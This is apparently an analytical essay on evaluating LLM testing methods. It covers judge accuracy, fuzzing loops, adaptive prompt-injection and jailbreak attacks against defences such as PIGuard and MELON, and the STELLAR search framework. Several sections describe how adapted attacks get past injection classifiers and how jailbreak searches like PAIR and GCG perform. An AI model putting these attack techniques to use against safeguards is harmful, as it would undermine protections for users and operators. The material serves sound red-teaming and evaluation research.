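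In about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model, the outputs violated the expected relation 18 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 0 to 80 per cent depending on the relation, and was highest when the test swapped two entities in a one-directional relationship, where the model should report the opposite relationship.

A violation isn't always a failure. Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and found that about 60 per cent were real failures. (The paper labels this figure the "true positive (FP) rate", but its other results fit "true positive" better than "FP".) If those cases are representative, about 11 per cent of all tests exposed a real failure and 7 per cent raised a false alarm. The share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent depending on the relation and task.

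The method also misses failures. An assistant that always turns this permission into an obligation will mistranslate every paraphrase in the same way and satisfy the relation. Cho and colleagues could count such cases because they used datasets with known answers. Judging by their breakdown for each relation, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held in about 26 per cent of tests. In another 11 per cent, the original answer was right but the relation failed, so checking only the original answers would have found nothing. Each method therefore finds failures that the other misses, though some of that 11 per cent must be false alarms.

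Only one of the four tasks behind these results, question answering, produces free text, and the instruction in the published example is to answer in one short sentence. Translation and summarization weren't tested, although the catalogue has 24 relations for translation. Two long answers can differ harmlessly in many more ways than two short ones, so the share of false alarms could well be higher for long answers.

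### Invalid tests

Mutation itself causes many false alarms. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) asked people to assess tests from four techniques, most of them based on replacing words. They found that 44 per cent of the tests were false alarms and 85 per cent had a changed meaning, unnatural language or both. One technique changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" in a film review but kept the expected label as negative. Another replaced "charged" with "indicted", a synonym in the legal sense, in a question about whether to leave an iPhone plugged in once it was "100% charged".

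The four techniques are old, and a modern language model should write better paraphrases, though the improvement may be smaller than one would hope. LLMORPH uses a language model for its more complex changes, and about 40 per cent of its checked violations were still false alarms. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and LLMORPH's false alarms can also come from comparing the outputs. But Cho and colleagues consider some false alarms unavoidable even when a language model does the rewriting.

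Replacing a word is also more likely to change the correct answer in translation than in the labelling tasks that Huang and colleagues studied. For example, replacing "lease" with "contract" would leave the label "permission" correct but change the correct translation.

AEON is an automatic filter for such tests. Altering one word barely changes the similarity score of a whole sentence, so AEON also compares the few words around each change. Given one test that had kept its meaning and one that hadn't, it ranked them correctly about 74 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which tests a person should read first, but not to discard tests without a human check.

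Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, search for a group of relations that causes many violations with few tokens. Running every relation on every input takes too many model calls, especially when relations can be combined, for example by deleting one character and swapping two others. To discount distorted inputs, they multiply each relation's violation rate by the similarity between the original and changed texts. In their example, a relation with a violation rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. Another has a higher violation rate, 0.68, but scores only 0.07 because it damages the text so badly that the similarity falls to 0.11.

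In a comparison of four search algorithms with random search on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, an evolutionary algorithm called MOEA/D found the best groups of changes in every case. It had the most overhead, though, and a simpler genetic algorithm came close. Two kinds of change dominated the selected groups across tasks: "graphical transformation" and replacing words with synonyms suggested by the context.

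The second result needs some caution because substituting a contextual synonym can easily change a sentence's meaning while keeping its embedding similarity high, as when "must" replaces "may". A search that rewards violations will favour both relations that expose real failures and relations that produce invalid tests that look valid, and the similarity weight can't fully separate them. A sample of violations from each selected relation is worth checking by hand before giving that relation priority.

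### Checking facts against a record

Some free-text answers come with data that a program can check exactly. *STELLAR*'s in-car assistant returns a sentence for the driver and a structured record of each venue, including its type, cuisine and rating. If a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4 and the record describes a Chinese one, a program can find the error without interpreting the sentence. *STELLAR* scores the answer by comparing each requested feature with the record, giving the type of venue twice the weight of the others. An empty list gets full marks if no suitable venue exists.

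Such checks can also be wrong. When the assistant returns several venues, only the best match counts, so one good suggestion can hide several bad ones. The published formula also measures the distance between the requested and returned ratings, so taken literally, it penalizes a restaurant rated 5 when the driver asked for at least 4, though the released code may handle minimums properly. The sentence could also misdescribe the right restaurant even when the record is correct.

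To check a contract's English translation, a tester could list the contract's parties, dates, sums and notice periods, and record whether each clause permits or requires something. A program can compare dates and sums directly. A person or model must still interpret the English to decide whether it expresses a permission, but should do this more reliably than judging the whole translation, because the question is much narrower.

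### How accurate are model judges?

A model judge reads the input and the answer and gives a verdict or a score. Its precision is the share of answers it flags as failures that really are failures, and its recall is the share of real failures that it flags.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of human raters on 596 responses to harmful requests. A classifier trained for this task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. One of these chat models would flag 6 of 100 harmful answers and another would flag 65, so the measured success rate could differ tenfold even if the system under test stayed the same.

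*STELLAR* reports F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for its judge, GPT-4o mini. The judge scored 0.79 on 1,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs about safety. For the in-car assistant, it scored 0.71 against the majority votes of ten people on only 30 pairs. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.79 would mean that about one in five alarms on the safety pairs was false.

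The human raters didn't always agree either. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. The raters reached 0.62 on whether a response was relevant and 0.69 on whether it offered a next step, but only 0.43 on whether it was direct. Directness counts for 30 per cent of the response score, and a response fails if it scores below 0.75. If the best level on each question earns full marks and the worst earns none, a relevant and helpful answer that is too wordy scores 0.70 and fails. That may be the right rule for a driver, but anyone reporting such failures should say that they include answers that were only too wordy.

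### Why most alarms can be false

Precision measured on a test set doesn't carry over to a system that rarely fails. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of an assistant's answers are real failures, and that a judge catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good answers. In 10,000 runs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good answers | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
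| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 alarms, or 18 per cent, are real. In general, with b for the share of answers that are failures, s for the share of failures caught and f for the share of good answers flagged:

precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

If a quarter of the answers were failures, 94 per cent of the same judge's alarms would be correct. The same judge can therefore work well on one model and become almost useless on a more robust successor. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.45 per cent of good answers if half its alarms were to be correct. LLM-Fuzzer's judge matched human labels on about 96 per cent of a validation set and differed from them on about 4 per cent, which is eight times that failure rate.

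A fuzzing loop magnifies the effect of judge errors because it keeps trying until the judge flags an answer. If an assistant never fails and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of its answers, a fixed set with one query per seed will report failures for about 2 per cent of seeds. A loop with up to 200 queries per seed will report failures for 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. This assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't, so the real figure would probably be lower. Still, a loop can report far more failures than a fixed set even when the assistant never fails.

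The loop also mutates the inputs with the highest scores, whether the answers are bad or the judge has misgraded them. Suppose the mutated inputs produce a style of answer for which the judge wrongly flags 20 per cent of good answers instead of 2. If real failures are no more common among these answers, precision falls from 18 to about 2 per cent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-labelled responses that five attack methods had obtained from four open models. On a balanced subset, four automatic judges were only slightly better than chance on average. This result may not hold for judges in general, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most plain refusals, and those are easy to grade. It is still relevant to fuzzing, because a fuzzing loop reports the responses its judge flags.

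Repeated sampling made measured success rates especially unreliable. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request and keeps the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

The evidence that searches select for a judge's mistakes is less clear. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as attacks progressed, as expected if the searches were selecting for grading errors. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so some of the searches may not have been working.

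### Making the verdicts more reliable

A second judge can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. An equally accurate second judge would confirm about 40 of the 45 real failures in the table and only 4 of the 199 false alarms, so 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. If it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, only 29 per cent would be real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges share mistakes. For some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and averaging their scores didn't solve the problem.

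The second judge should therefore differ from the first as much as possible and take no part in guiding the search. *STELLAR*'s safety study does not meet this standard, because the same model produces both the score that guides the search and the final verdict, using a different prompt for each. Where structured data is available, comparing the answer with it would be a better second check, because that comparison is unlikely to share a language model's weaknesses.

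People should also read a random sample of the flagged answers. If they confirm 18 of 100 as failures, the judge's precision is probably between about 12 and 27 per cent, and the tester can correct the failure count accordingly. Estimating how many failures the judge misses is harder. In the example above, only 5 of the 9,756 passed answers are failures, so reading 200 of them would probably find none. Mixing answers with known mistakes, such as translations with "must" in place of "may", into the set the judge grades gives a much better measure of recall.

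*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request, not just the first. If each has an independent 18 per cent chance of being a real failure, ten give an 86 per cent chance of at least one. Someone still has to identify the real failure, and responses flagged for the same reason aren't independent. The paper also proposes keeping only requests that judges grade accurately, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70 per cent. This makes comparisons more reliable, but it may remove the subtle kinds of harm that a tester most needs to find.

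Testers should also choose thresholds before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours their method. *STELLAR* sets its threshold halfway between a perfect score and a borderline one, and reports results for other thresholds in its supplementary material. A threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor choice, as BASFuzz's 0.2 is.

### One run is a sample

Even a perfect oracle judges only one answer, and the same input may produce a different answer on the next run. If the assistant mistranslates the original clause 5 per cent of the time, and a loop runs 200 harmless variants once each, about ten of them will fail even though none of the mutations made any difference. Xiao and colleagues average over repeats of a whole experiment, which steadies the overall success rate but doesn't show how often any particular failing input fails.

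Cho and colleagues conclude that this randomness isn't a major concern for metamorphic testing. That may be true of their tasks, where most answers are labels or short phrases, but longer answers have more places where runs can diverge. One relation in their catalogue, originally for fake-news detection, leaves the input unchanged and expects the same output. It is a useful control because its violation rate would show how many violations to expect from randomness alone.

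Suppose a loop finds a rewording of the clause after which the assistant writes "must" instead of "may". The tester sets that run aside, because the loop picked the variant for having failed, and runs both versions 20 more times with the same model and settings. A person reads all 40 translations:

| Input | Wrong translations | Failure rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
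| Reworded clause | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

If the two inputs had the same failure rate, a difference this large would turn up about 2 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). This is fairly good evidence that the rewording matters, although its effect could be much smaller or larger than 35 percentage points. A tester who tries 100 candidates should expect one or two to show a difference this large by chance, and should retest those with the largest differences.

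The repeats take 40 queries per candidate, so it makes sense to run most variants once and repeat only those that fail. Human reading matters because repetition doesn't correct a biased judge. If a judge misclassifies a particular phrase, it may flag it in all 20 runs.

The same arithmetic applies after a developer fixes the problem. After twenty correct translations in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.5 per cent would take about 600 runs without a failure.

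## Does feedback find failures that fixed sets miss?

To isolate the effect of feedback, a tester has to compare guided search with unguided search, which makes the same number of attempts from the same starting points but ignores the system's responses. Researchers often argue for feedback by showing instead that inputs adapted to a system break it more often than inputs written in advance. But an adaptive method also usually makes many attempts at each case where a fixed set makes one, and its inputs often come from a better writer.

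Let F be the success rate of a fixed set with one input per case, U(B) the rate for unguided search with B queries per case, and G(B) the rate for guided search with the same budget. Then:

G(B) − F = [U(B) − F] + [G(B) − U(B)]

The static-to-adaptive gap, G(B) − F, is the sum of the effect of trying more inputs, U(B) − F, and the effect of feedback, G(B) − U(B). The effect of trying more inputs can be very large. If every input has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a failure, a fixed set with one input per case finds a failure in 5 per cent of cases, while 50 unguided attempts per case find at least one in 92 per cent.

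### Adapted attacks against fixed ones

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes a test of agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest attack included in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks from an office environment, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

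The held-back tasks make this result fairly convincing, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. But people adapted the attacks by hand, and CAISI doesn't report how many drafts they tried. The test shows the value of attacks made for one target, but not whether an automated loop would have found them.

CAISI also tested attacks without adapting them. Across five planted tasks, they succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, and trying each attack 25 times raised the average to 80 per cent. If every case had the same independent 57 per cent chance, nearly all would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so the agent must have resisted some cases almost every time. Repetition helps when the outcome varies from run to run, but the remaining cases need a different input.

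*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks against seven existing defences on two small open models. For each defence, it takes the highest success rate among five fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive ones. Averaged over the defences, this rate rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose by 11.5 points, from about 12 to 24 per cent.

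However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on the full set would have cost too much. He et al. chose 40 cases that at least one simple fixed attack had already broken on the undefended model. They took ten from each of AgentDojo's four environments and preferred cases where the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Some of the 20-point rise on Qwen3-4B may therefore come from using cases that were easier to attack. The paper doesn't report how the five fixed attacks performed on the same 40 cases, which would show how much.

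Comparing each defence with the undefended model avoids most of the problem, because both then face the same cases. These are the average success rates over all the attacks on Qwen3-4B:

| Defence | Fixed attacks (420 cases) | Adaptive attacks (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
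| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

PIGuard is a classifier that screens the text an agent retrieves. It seems to stop nine in ten of the fixed attacks that would otherwise succeed, but none of the adaptive ones. The choice of cases can't explain that contrast, because sandwiching, which puts reminders around the retrieved text, roughly halves the success rate of both kinds of attack. Results from the fixed attacks were therefore a reasonable guide to the defences that mark or surround the text, but badly misleading about the classifiers. This fits He and colleagues' explanation that a classifier learns from a limited set of known attacks and misses the same request in other words.

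However, adaptive search evidently misses some failures that fixed inputs find. At least one simple fixed attack had broken each of the 40 cases on the undefended Qwen3-4B, but the strongest adaptive attack broke only 57.5 per cent of them. The comparison favours the fixed attacks, because six fixed templates contributed to the selection of cases and success by any one of them was enough.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences, although the original evaluations had typically found success rates near zero.

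For jailbreaks, the gap depends heavily on the model. The best prompt optimiser that Shamsi and colleagues tried raised the mean danger score of Llama 4 Maverick from 0.22 to 0.62, but raised that of Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 0.65 to 0.77. Gemini's higher starting score left less room for a rise. The study has no unguided control, such as an equal number of system prompts written without seeing the scores, so its results don't show how much of the rise came from feedback.

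### When adaptation gains little

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) found a much smaller gap when it tested a defence on Gemma 4 26B. In this defence, the model first rewrites untrusted text as plain statements of fact, then sees each piece labelled with how far to trust it. The defence stopped 94 per cent of fixed injections and 87 per cent of adaptive ones. One adaptive method, an optimiser that coordinated injections across several sources, failed in all 30 of its scenarios.

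This is weak evidence that adaptation doesn't help. A defended rate of 87 per cent means four successful attacks in 30 scenarios. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 70 to 95 per cent and overlaps the interval for fixed injections, 88 to 97 per cent. Even zero successful attacks in 30 scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 10 per cent.

The attackers were also limited to ten iterations. In tests by He and colleagues, the median successful attack on MetaSecAlign took 11, so a limit of ten could have missed about half of those successes, although what counts as an iteration differs between attacks.

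RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose, also shows almost no gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. They trained it on varied attacks from an adaptive attacker, and on Qwen3-4B fixed and adaptive attacks each succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time on average. The most successful adaptive attack succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases. The same team designed the defence and ran the attacks, so an outside test would be more persuasive. Still, a large gap is probably specific to defences fitted to old attacks, so developers shouldn't assume every system has one.

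### What else changes along with feedback

The adaptive attacks in the June 2026 study had very different query budgets. Four of them have a stated limit per case. The success rates below are averages over the seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B:

| Adaptive attack | Queries allowed per case | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic Search | 200 | 41.8% |
| AutoInject | 260 | 30.7% |
| PISmith | 80 | 16.1% |
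| RL-Hammer | 80 | 13.6% |

The attacks with at least 200 queries succeeded at least about twice as often as those with 80. The larger budget may explain the gap, but the study doesn't prove it, because the attacks also used different methods. The results are a poor guide to the performance of trained attackers. He et al. trained a new PISmith attacker for each case using 80 queries, whereas PISmith's developers trained one attacker on 100 examples and reused it everywhere.

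Each fixed attack had one query per case. A fairer baseline would count a case as broken if any of the five fixed attacks broke it. The fixed set would still have only 5 queries against 200, but the comparison would give some idea of how well varied attacks work without feedback.

Reporting only the best of several attacks can also widen the gap, especially when the adaptive attacks are tested on fewer cases. Suppose six attacks each have a true success rate of 25 per cent, and their results are independent. On 40 cases, the best of the six would appear about 9 points better by chance. On 420 cases, the best of five such attacks would appear only 2 or 3 points better.

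Genetic Search did best against all seven defences on both models, so He and colleagues would have reported the same adaptive figures if they had chosen it in advance. Chance therefore probably isn't the main explanation here. The choice of summary still matters, because averaging over all the attacks instead of taking the best one cuts the rise on Qwen3-4B from 20 points to 11.

Unlike a fixed template, Genetic Search also uses one language model to write injections based on earlier attempts, and another to grade each failed attempt from 0 to 10 and explain the grade. Some of its success may come from using a capable model to write the injections, which would produce varied ones even without the grades. The same may be true of one of the optimisers in the study by Shamsi and colleagues, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to reflect on attempts against much smaller models such as Qwen 3 8B. But that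 optimiser wasn't the most effective on any of the four models tested, so the use of a strong model can't be the whole explanation.

The best control for testing feedback uses the same writer but hides the responses from it. Wallace and colleagues came close to this when they compared informed and independent attempts by GPT-Red, and the informed attempts did better.

### A search over features instead of sentences

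A direct comparison of guided and random search comes from *STELLAR*, a testing framework from BMW and the Technical University of Munich. Its search doesn't edit sentences. It describes each test as a vector, a list of feature values, and a language model then writes a sentence to match. There are three groups of features:

- **Content** covers what the user asks for. For the in-car assistant, this includes the type of venue, the cuisine, the price and the minimum rating.
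- **Style** covers how the user asks, for example politely, in slang or indirectly.
- **Perturbation** covers noise, such as missing words, fillers like "eh", and words replaced by others that sound the same.

The navigation tests have 13 features, which allow 11,664,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, running them all would take almost two years. The search explores them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and combines the most promising ones:

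1. The search draws 20 random vectors.
2. Rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
3. GPT-4o mini turns each vector into a request of at most 12 words, with ten example requests to imitate.
4. The assistant answers, and the framework scores both the wording of the answer and the venues returned. Lower scores are worse for the assistant and better for the search.
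5. The search picks parents with low scores. Crossover swaps some of their features, and mutation replaces others with new values.
6. The framework runs the new requests, and the search keeps 20 vectors for the next round.

Each navigation test has two scores, so the search ranks vectors highest when no other vector scores lower on both. For example, it can keep both a request that leads to a rambling answer about the right restaurant and one that leads to a concise answer about the wrong restaurant. Among vectors of equal rank, it favors those whose scores differ most from the rest. The framework also discards requests nearly identical to others, so the same failure isn't counted many times.

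The sentence writer is a possible weak point, because the score is meaningless if a request doesn't match its vector. Two experts outside the project reviewed 50 generated navigation requests and on average judged 93.5 per cent of them valid.

### One crossover in numbers

Suppose one vector asks for a restaurant with Italian food and a rating of 4. The assistant suggests a Chinese restaurant rated 4. The type of venue has a weight of 2 and the other features a weight of 1. If the wrong cuisine earns nothing and the total is divided by the sum of the weights, the content score is:

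(2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.75

*STELLAR* counts a failure only when a score is below 0.75, so this answer passes even though it is plainly wrong. But its score is well below the maximum of 1, so the search is more likely to use the vector as a parent.

Suppose one parent specifies a restaurant with Italian food and a rating of 4, and the other specifies a bar with German food and a rating of 5. If crossover swaps the cuisines, one child specifies a restaurant with German food and a rating of 4, and the other a bar with Italian food and a rating of 5. The language model turns the second child into a request for an Italian bar with five stars, and the assistant suggests an Italian restaurant rated 4 instead.

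The type of venue now earns nothing and the cuisine earns full marks. To compare ratings, the framework converts them to numbers. If the possible values are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, they become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so ratings of 4 and 5 are 0.5 apart and the rating earns half marks. The score is:

(2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.375

This counts as a failure. A random search could also have drawn the Italian bar, but the near miss with the Chinese restaurant wouldn't have made that draw any more likely.

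### Guided against random search in the same time

*STELLAR* compares its feedback-guided search with a random search that draws vectors from the same features and has the same time limit, two hours per run for the safety study and three for navigation. This makes the comparison a good test of feedback. Equal time doesn't guarantee equal numbers of queries, so the study reports both the number and the share of tests that failed. All results are averages over six runs.

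A third method chooses tests that cover combinations of four features at a time. The safety study also includes ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a grid of feature combinations without feedback. ASTRAL uses its own, smaller set of features, so a comparison with it reflects both the choice of features and the use of feedback.

*STELLAR* found 2.5 times as many failures as the existing methods on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. The individual systems differed a good deal:

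- In the safety study, the failure rate averaged 2.2 times that of the best other method. The improvement was largest on Mistral 7B, where 80 per cent of the guided tests failed, and smallest on GPT-4o. On GPT-5-chat, 27 per cent failed.
- ASTRAL beat the random and combinatorial methods on only two of the six models in the safety study.
- In the navigation study, the failure rate averaged 2.5 times that of the other methods. It ranged from 24 per cent with GPT-5-chat to 39 per cent with Mistral 7B.
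- BMW's own assistant, which uses live data and can also answer questions about the car, showed a clear advantage for guided search too.

The differences were statistically significant, with large effects. Some of the extra failures may be grading errors, since a guided search, unlike a random one, tends to collect them. A human check of equal samples from both searches would show how many are.

Finding more failures isn't the same as finding more kinds of failure. To compare variety, the researchers pooled the failing inputs from all the methods, grouped similar ones into clusters and measured the share of clusters that each method reached:

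| Study | Model | *STELLAR* | Random search | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | DeepSeek-V2 16B | 79% | 89% | 56% |
| Safety | Mistral 7B | 82% | 92% | 58% |
| Safety | DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 89% | 65% |
| Safety | Qwen 3 8B | 86% | 91% | 61% |
| Safety | GPT-4o | 93% | 93% | 78% |
| Safety | GPT-5-chat | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Navigation, open data | Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | – |
| Navigation, open data | DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | – |
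| Navigation, open data | GPT-5-chat | 96% | 87% | – |
| Navigation, BMW | GPT-5-chat | 99% | 96% | – |

Random search reached more clusters than guided search on four of the six models in the safety study, although it found far fewer failures. Failures were easy to find on those models, and guided search seems to have concentrated on a few productive areas. Guided search reached more clusters on GPT-5-chat, where failures were rarer and random search may not have found enough of them to reach every cluster. Feedback therefore seems most useful on systems that rarely fail, but the evidence is only three comparisons with one model.

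The researchers also sorted the failures of BMW's assistant into nine types and showed them to an expert who tests such systems. Two types were new to him. In the first, the assistant misread the name of a venue after a small change in the request, and in the second, it showed the driver technical text meant for other software. Guided search produced 83 per cent of the failures of the first type and 60 per cent of the second. The other methods found some failures of all nine types, so on this system feedback greatly increased the number of examples but didn't reveal a type of failure that unguided tests had missed.

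Guided search accounted for 91 per cent of the cases in one of the nine types, where the call to the assistant's server failed. Such a failure could come from a server problem unrelated to the request. If the framework gives it a low score, the search will use that request as a parent and waste time on its variants. Rerunning those requests would show which ones reliably cause the error.

Feedback also beat random selection in the comparisons by Yu and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, but by a smaller margin. GreedyFuzz used feedback and still found few translation failures, so feedback alone does not guarantee that a fuzzer will find many.

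### Counting computation instead of queries

Two attacks can make the same number of queries but use very different amounts of computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore plot an attack's success against the computation it uses, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes roughly 2NL FLOPs.

For each query limit λ, they calculate two quantities:

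- R(λ) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds within λ queries.
- C(λ) is the average computation per request up to that point, including any helper model and the judge. An attack stops using computation on a request once it succeeds.

Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve. A convenient summary is the computation at which the success rate first reaches 50 per cent.

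The comparison covers three jailbreak attacks, with up to ten queries per request. The template attack picks one of eight known disguises at random each time and uses no feedback. PAIR gets feedback through a helper model. GCG needs access to the weights and uses gradients to choose changes to a string of tokens at the end of the request. Each GCG step counts as one query, but it evaluates 128 candidates and computes a gradient, which takes well over a hundred passes through the model.

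These are some of the results on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Each cell gives the success rate after ten queries, then the trillions of FLOPs needed to reach 50 per cent:

| Model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94%; 22.8 | 97%; 38.9 | 73%; 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86%; 21.2 | 98%; 31.3 | 36%; never |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 83%; 24.5 | 75%; 44.8 | 67%; 189.0 |
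| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 90%; 25.7 | 79%; 72.4 | 54%; 503.6 |

Whether PAIR or the templates perform better can depend on the measure. On Qwen3 4B, PAIR had a clearly higher success rate after ten queries, but the templates reached 50 per cent success with about a third less computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran both on nine models. After ten queries, PAIR had the higher success rate on three models, the templates had the higher rate on four, and the two tied on the rest. The templates reached 50 per cent with less computation on all nine.

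In this study, an attack without feedback did at least as well as one with it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two attacks also use different kinds of mutation. People wrote the templates after years of finding out what works, and the FLOP count leaves out that effort. A new kind of failure would have no such templates, so a feedback loop might be the better choice there.

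The ranking of systems can also change with the compute budget. Under PAIR, the ordinary version of Qwen3 4B resists attacks better than the safety-trained version at small budgets but worse at large ones, so a test at a single budget could rank either version first.

A curve also shows when more attempts of the same kind stop helping. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG inputs on a model with half a billion parameters and ran them unchanged on Qwen3 8B. The success rate rose over the first few steps, then levelled off at about 15 per cent, so further optimisation on the small model would probably not have helped.

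The judge in these experiments has 8 billion parameters and reads at least about 1,800 tokens per response. By the 2NL formula, one verdict takes about 29 trillion FLOPs, more than the published total for the template attack on any of the four models in the table. The published totals therefore seem to count the judge's compute differently. If they understate it, the templates' advantage over PAIR is smaller than it looks, because both attacks need a verdict on every response. The ranking could even reverse on models where PAIR needs fewer queries.

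The same kind of plot would make the prompt-injection results easier to interpret. The five fixed attacks, tried one after another, would give a short curve that ends at five agent runs per case. Genetic Search would give a curve that extends to 200 runs and includes the compute used by the models that write and grade its injections. An unguided version, with the same writer but no grades, would give a third curve. The vertical distance between the guided and unguided curves would be the benefit of feedback at each budget. Testers usually can't calculate FLOPs for commercial models, because the models' sizes are secret, but they can put the price of the calls on the horizontal axis instead.

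## What does coverage mean when the input is language, and when can testing stop?

In *STELLAR*'s safety study, guided search found more failures than random search, but on four of the six models random search reached more kinds of failure. Which search covered more depends on what the tester counts. Code coverage has a natural maximum, because a program has a fixed list of lines and a test either runs a line or doesn't. Language has no such list, so researchers have counted other things:

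| What the tester counts | What a full score would show | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of a feature grid | At least one test ran for every combination of the listed features | A list of features and a model to write matching inputs |
| Internal activations | Every neuron was active at least once | The model's weights |
| Spread of inputs in an embedding space | Nothing, because there is no full score | An embedding model |
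| Kinds of failure | The tests produced every kind of failure on the list | A way to sort failures into kinds |

### Cells of a feature grid

A tester can list the features of a request that might matter, give each a few values, and treat every combination as a cell. Coverage is then the share of cells with at least one test. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025), the baseline in *STELLAR*'s safety study, crosses 14 safety categories with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, which gives 420 cells. One cell, for example, is for requests about financial crime, written in slang and backed by a claim of expert support. GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each cell, 1,260 prompts in all. It had 20 example prompts per category to learn from, all of which had already drawn unsafe answers, and most versions of the tool also gave it examples of each style and technique.

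This procedure fills every cell by design, so the full score describes only the test set, not the system under test. The score also does not show whether filling the grid helps. Ugarte and colleagues compared ASTRAL with 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, a fixed collection of unsafe requests. On five of seven models, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions found more than twice as many failures as the BeaverTails prompts. On the other two models, the best version found 22 per cent more on Llama 3 and 31 per cent more on Vicuna.

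That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grid. The fixed sample had 90 prompts in each category, so it was just as balanced by subject. ASTRAL's prompts had more varied styles, but the model that wrote them was also given examples that worked. A better control would give the same model the same examples and have it write 1,260 prompts without a grid.

The smaller failure counts are somewhat uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. In a separate trial it flagged about 2.4 per cent of safe answers as unsafe, which would mean about 30 false alarms in 1,260 safe answers. One version of ASTRAL found only 21 failures in Llama 2, so all of them may be false alarms.

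Researchers also used ASTRAL to test OpenAI's o3-mini before its release. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) still describes it as a hypothesis that more varied inputs reveal a wider range of problems.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *STELLAR* by the same group, tests this more directly. It again compares random sampling with the combinatorial method, which covers four features at a time. Both used the same list of features, so the main difference was how evenly they covered it. In the safety tests, the combinatorial method averaged 83 failures per run and random sampling 77. On an open-source assistant that controls car functions, the combinatorial method found 57 failures and random sampling 25. But when equal-sized samples of those failures were compared, the combinatorial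 method's samples included only 28 per cent of the known kinds of failure, while those from random sampling included 54 per cent. Covering the features evenly evidently doesn't guarantee that the failures found will be spread evenly across kinds.

Grids also grow quickly. A grid with eight features of five values each has 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. At five seconds per test, running each combination once would take about 22.6 days, and a ninth feature would raise that to 113 days. *STELLAR* uses this example to argue that ASTRAL's approach doesn't scale. The argument is right for large grids, such as the 1.87 billion combinations in the car-control tests, which would take almost 300 years. It is weaker for *STELLAR*'s own safety study, which also has eight features but, by the published count, only 5,600 combinations, which would take less than eight hours.

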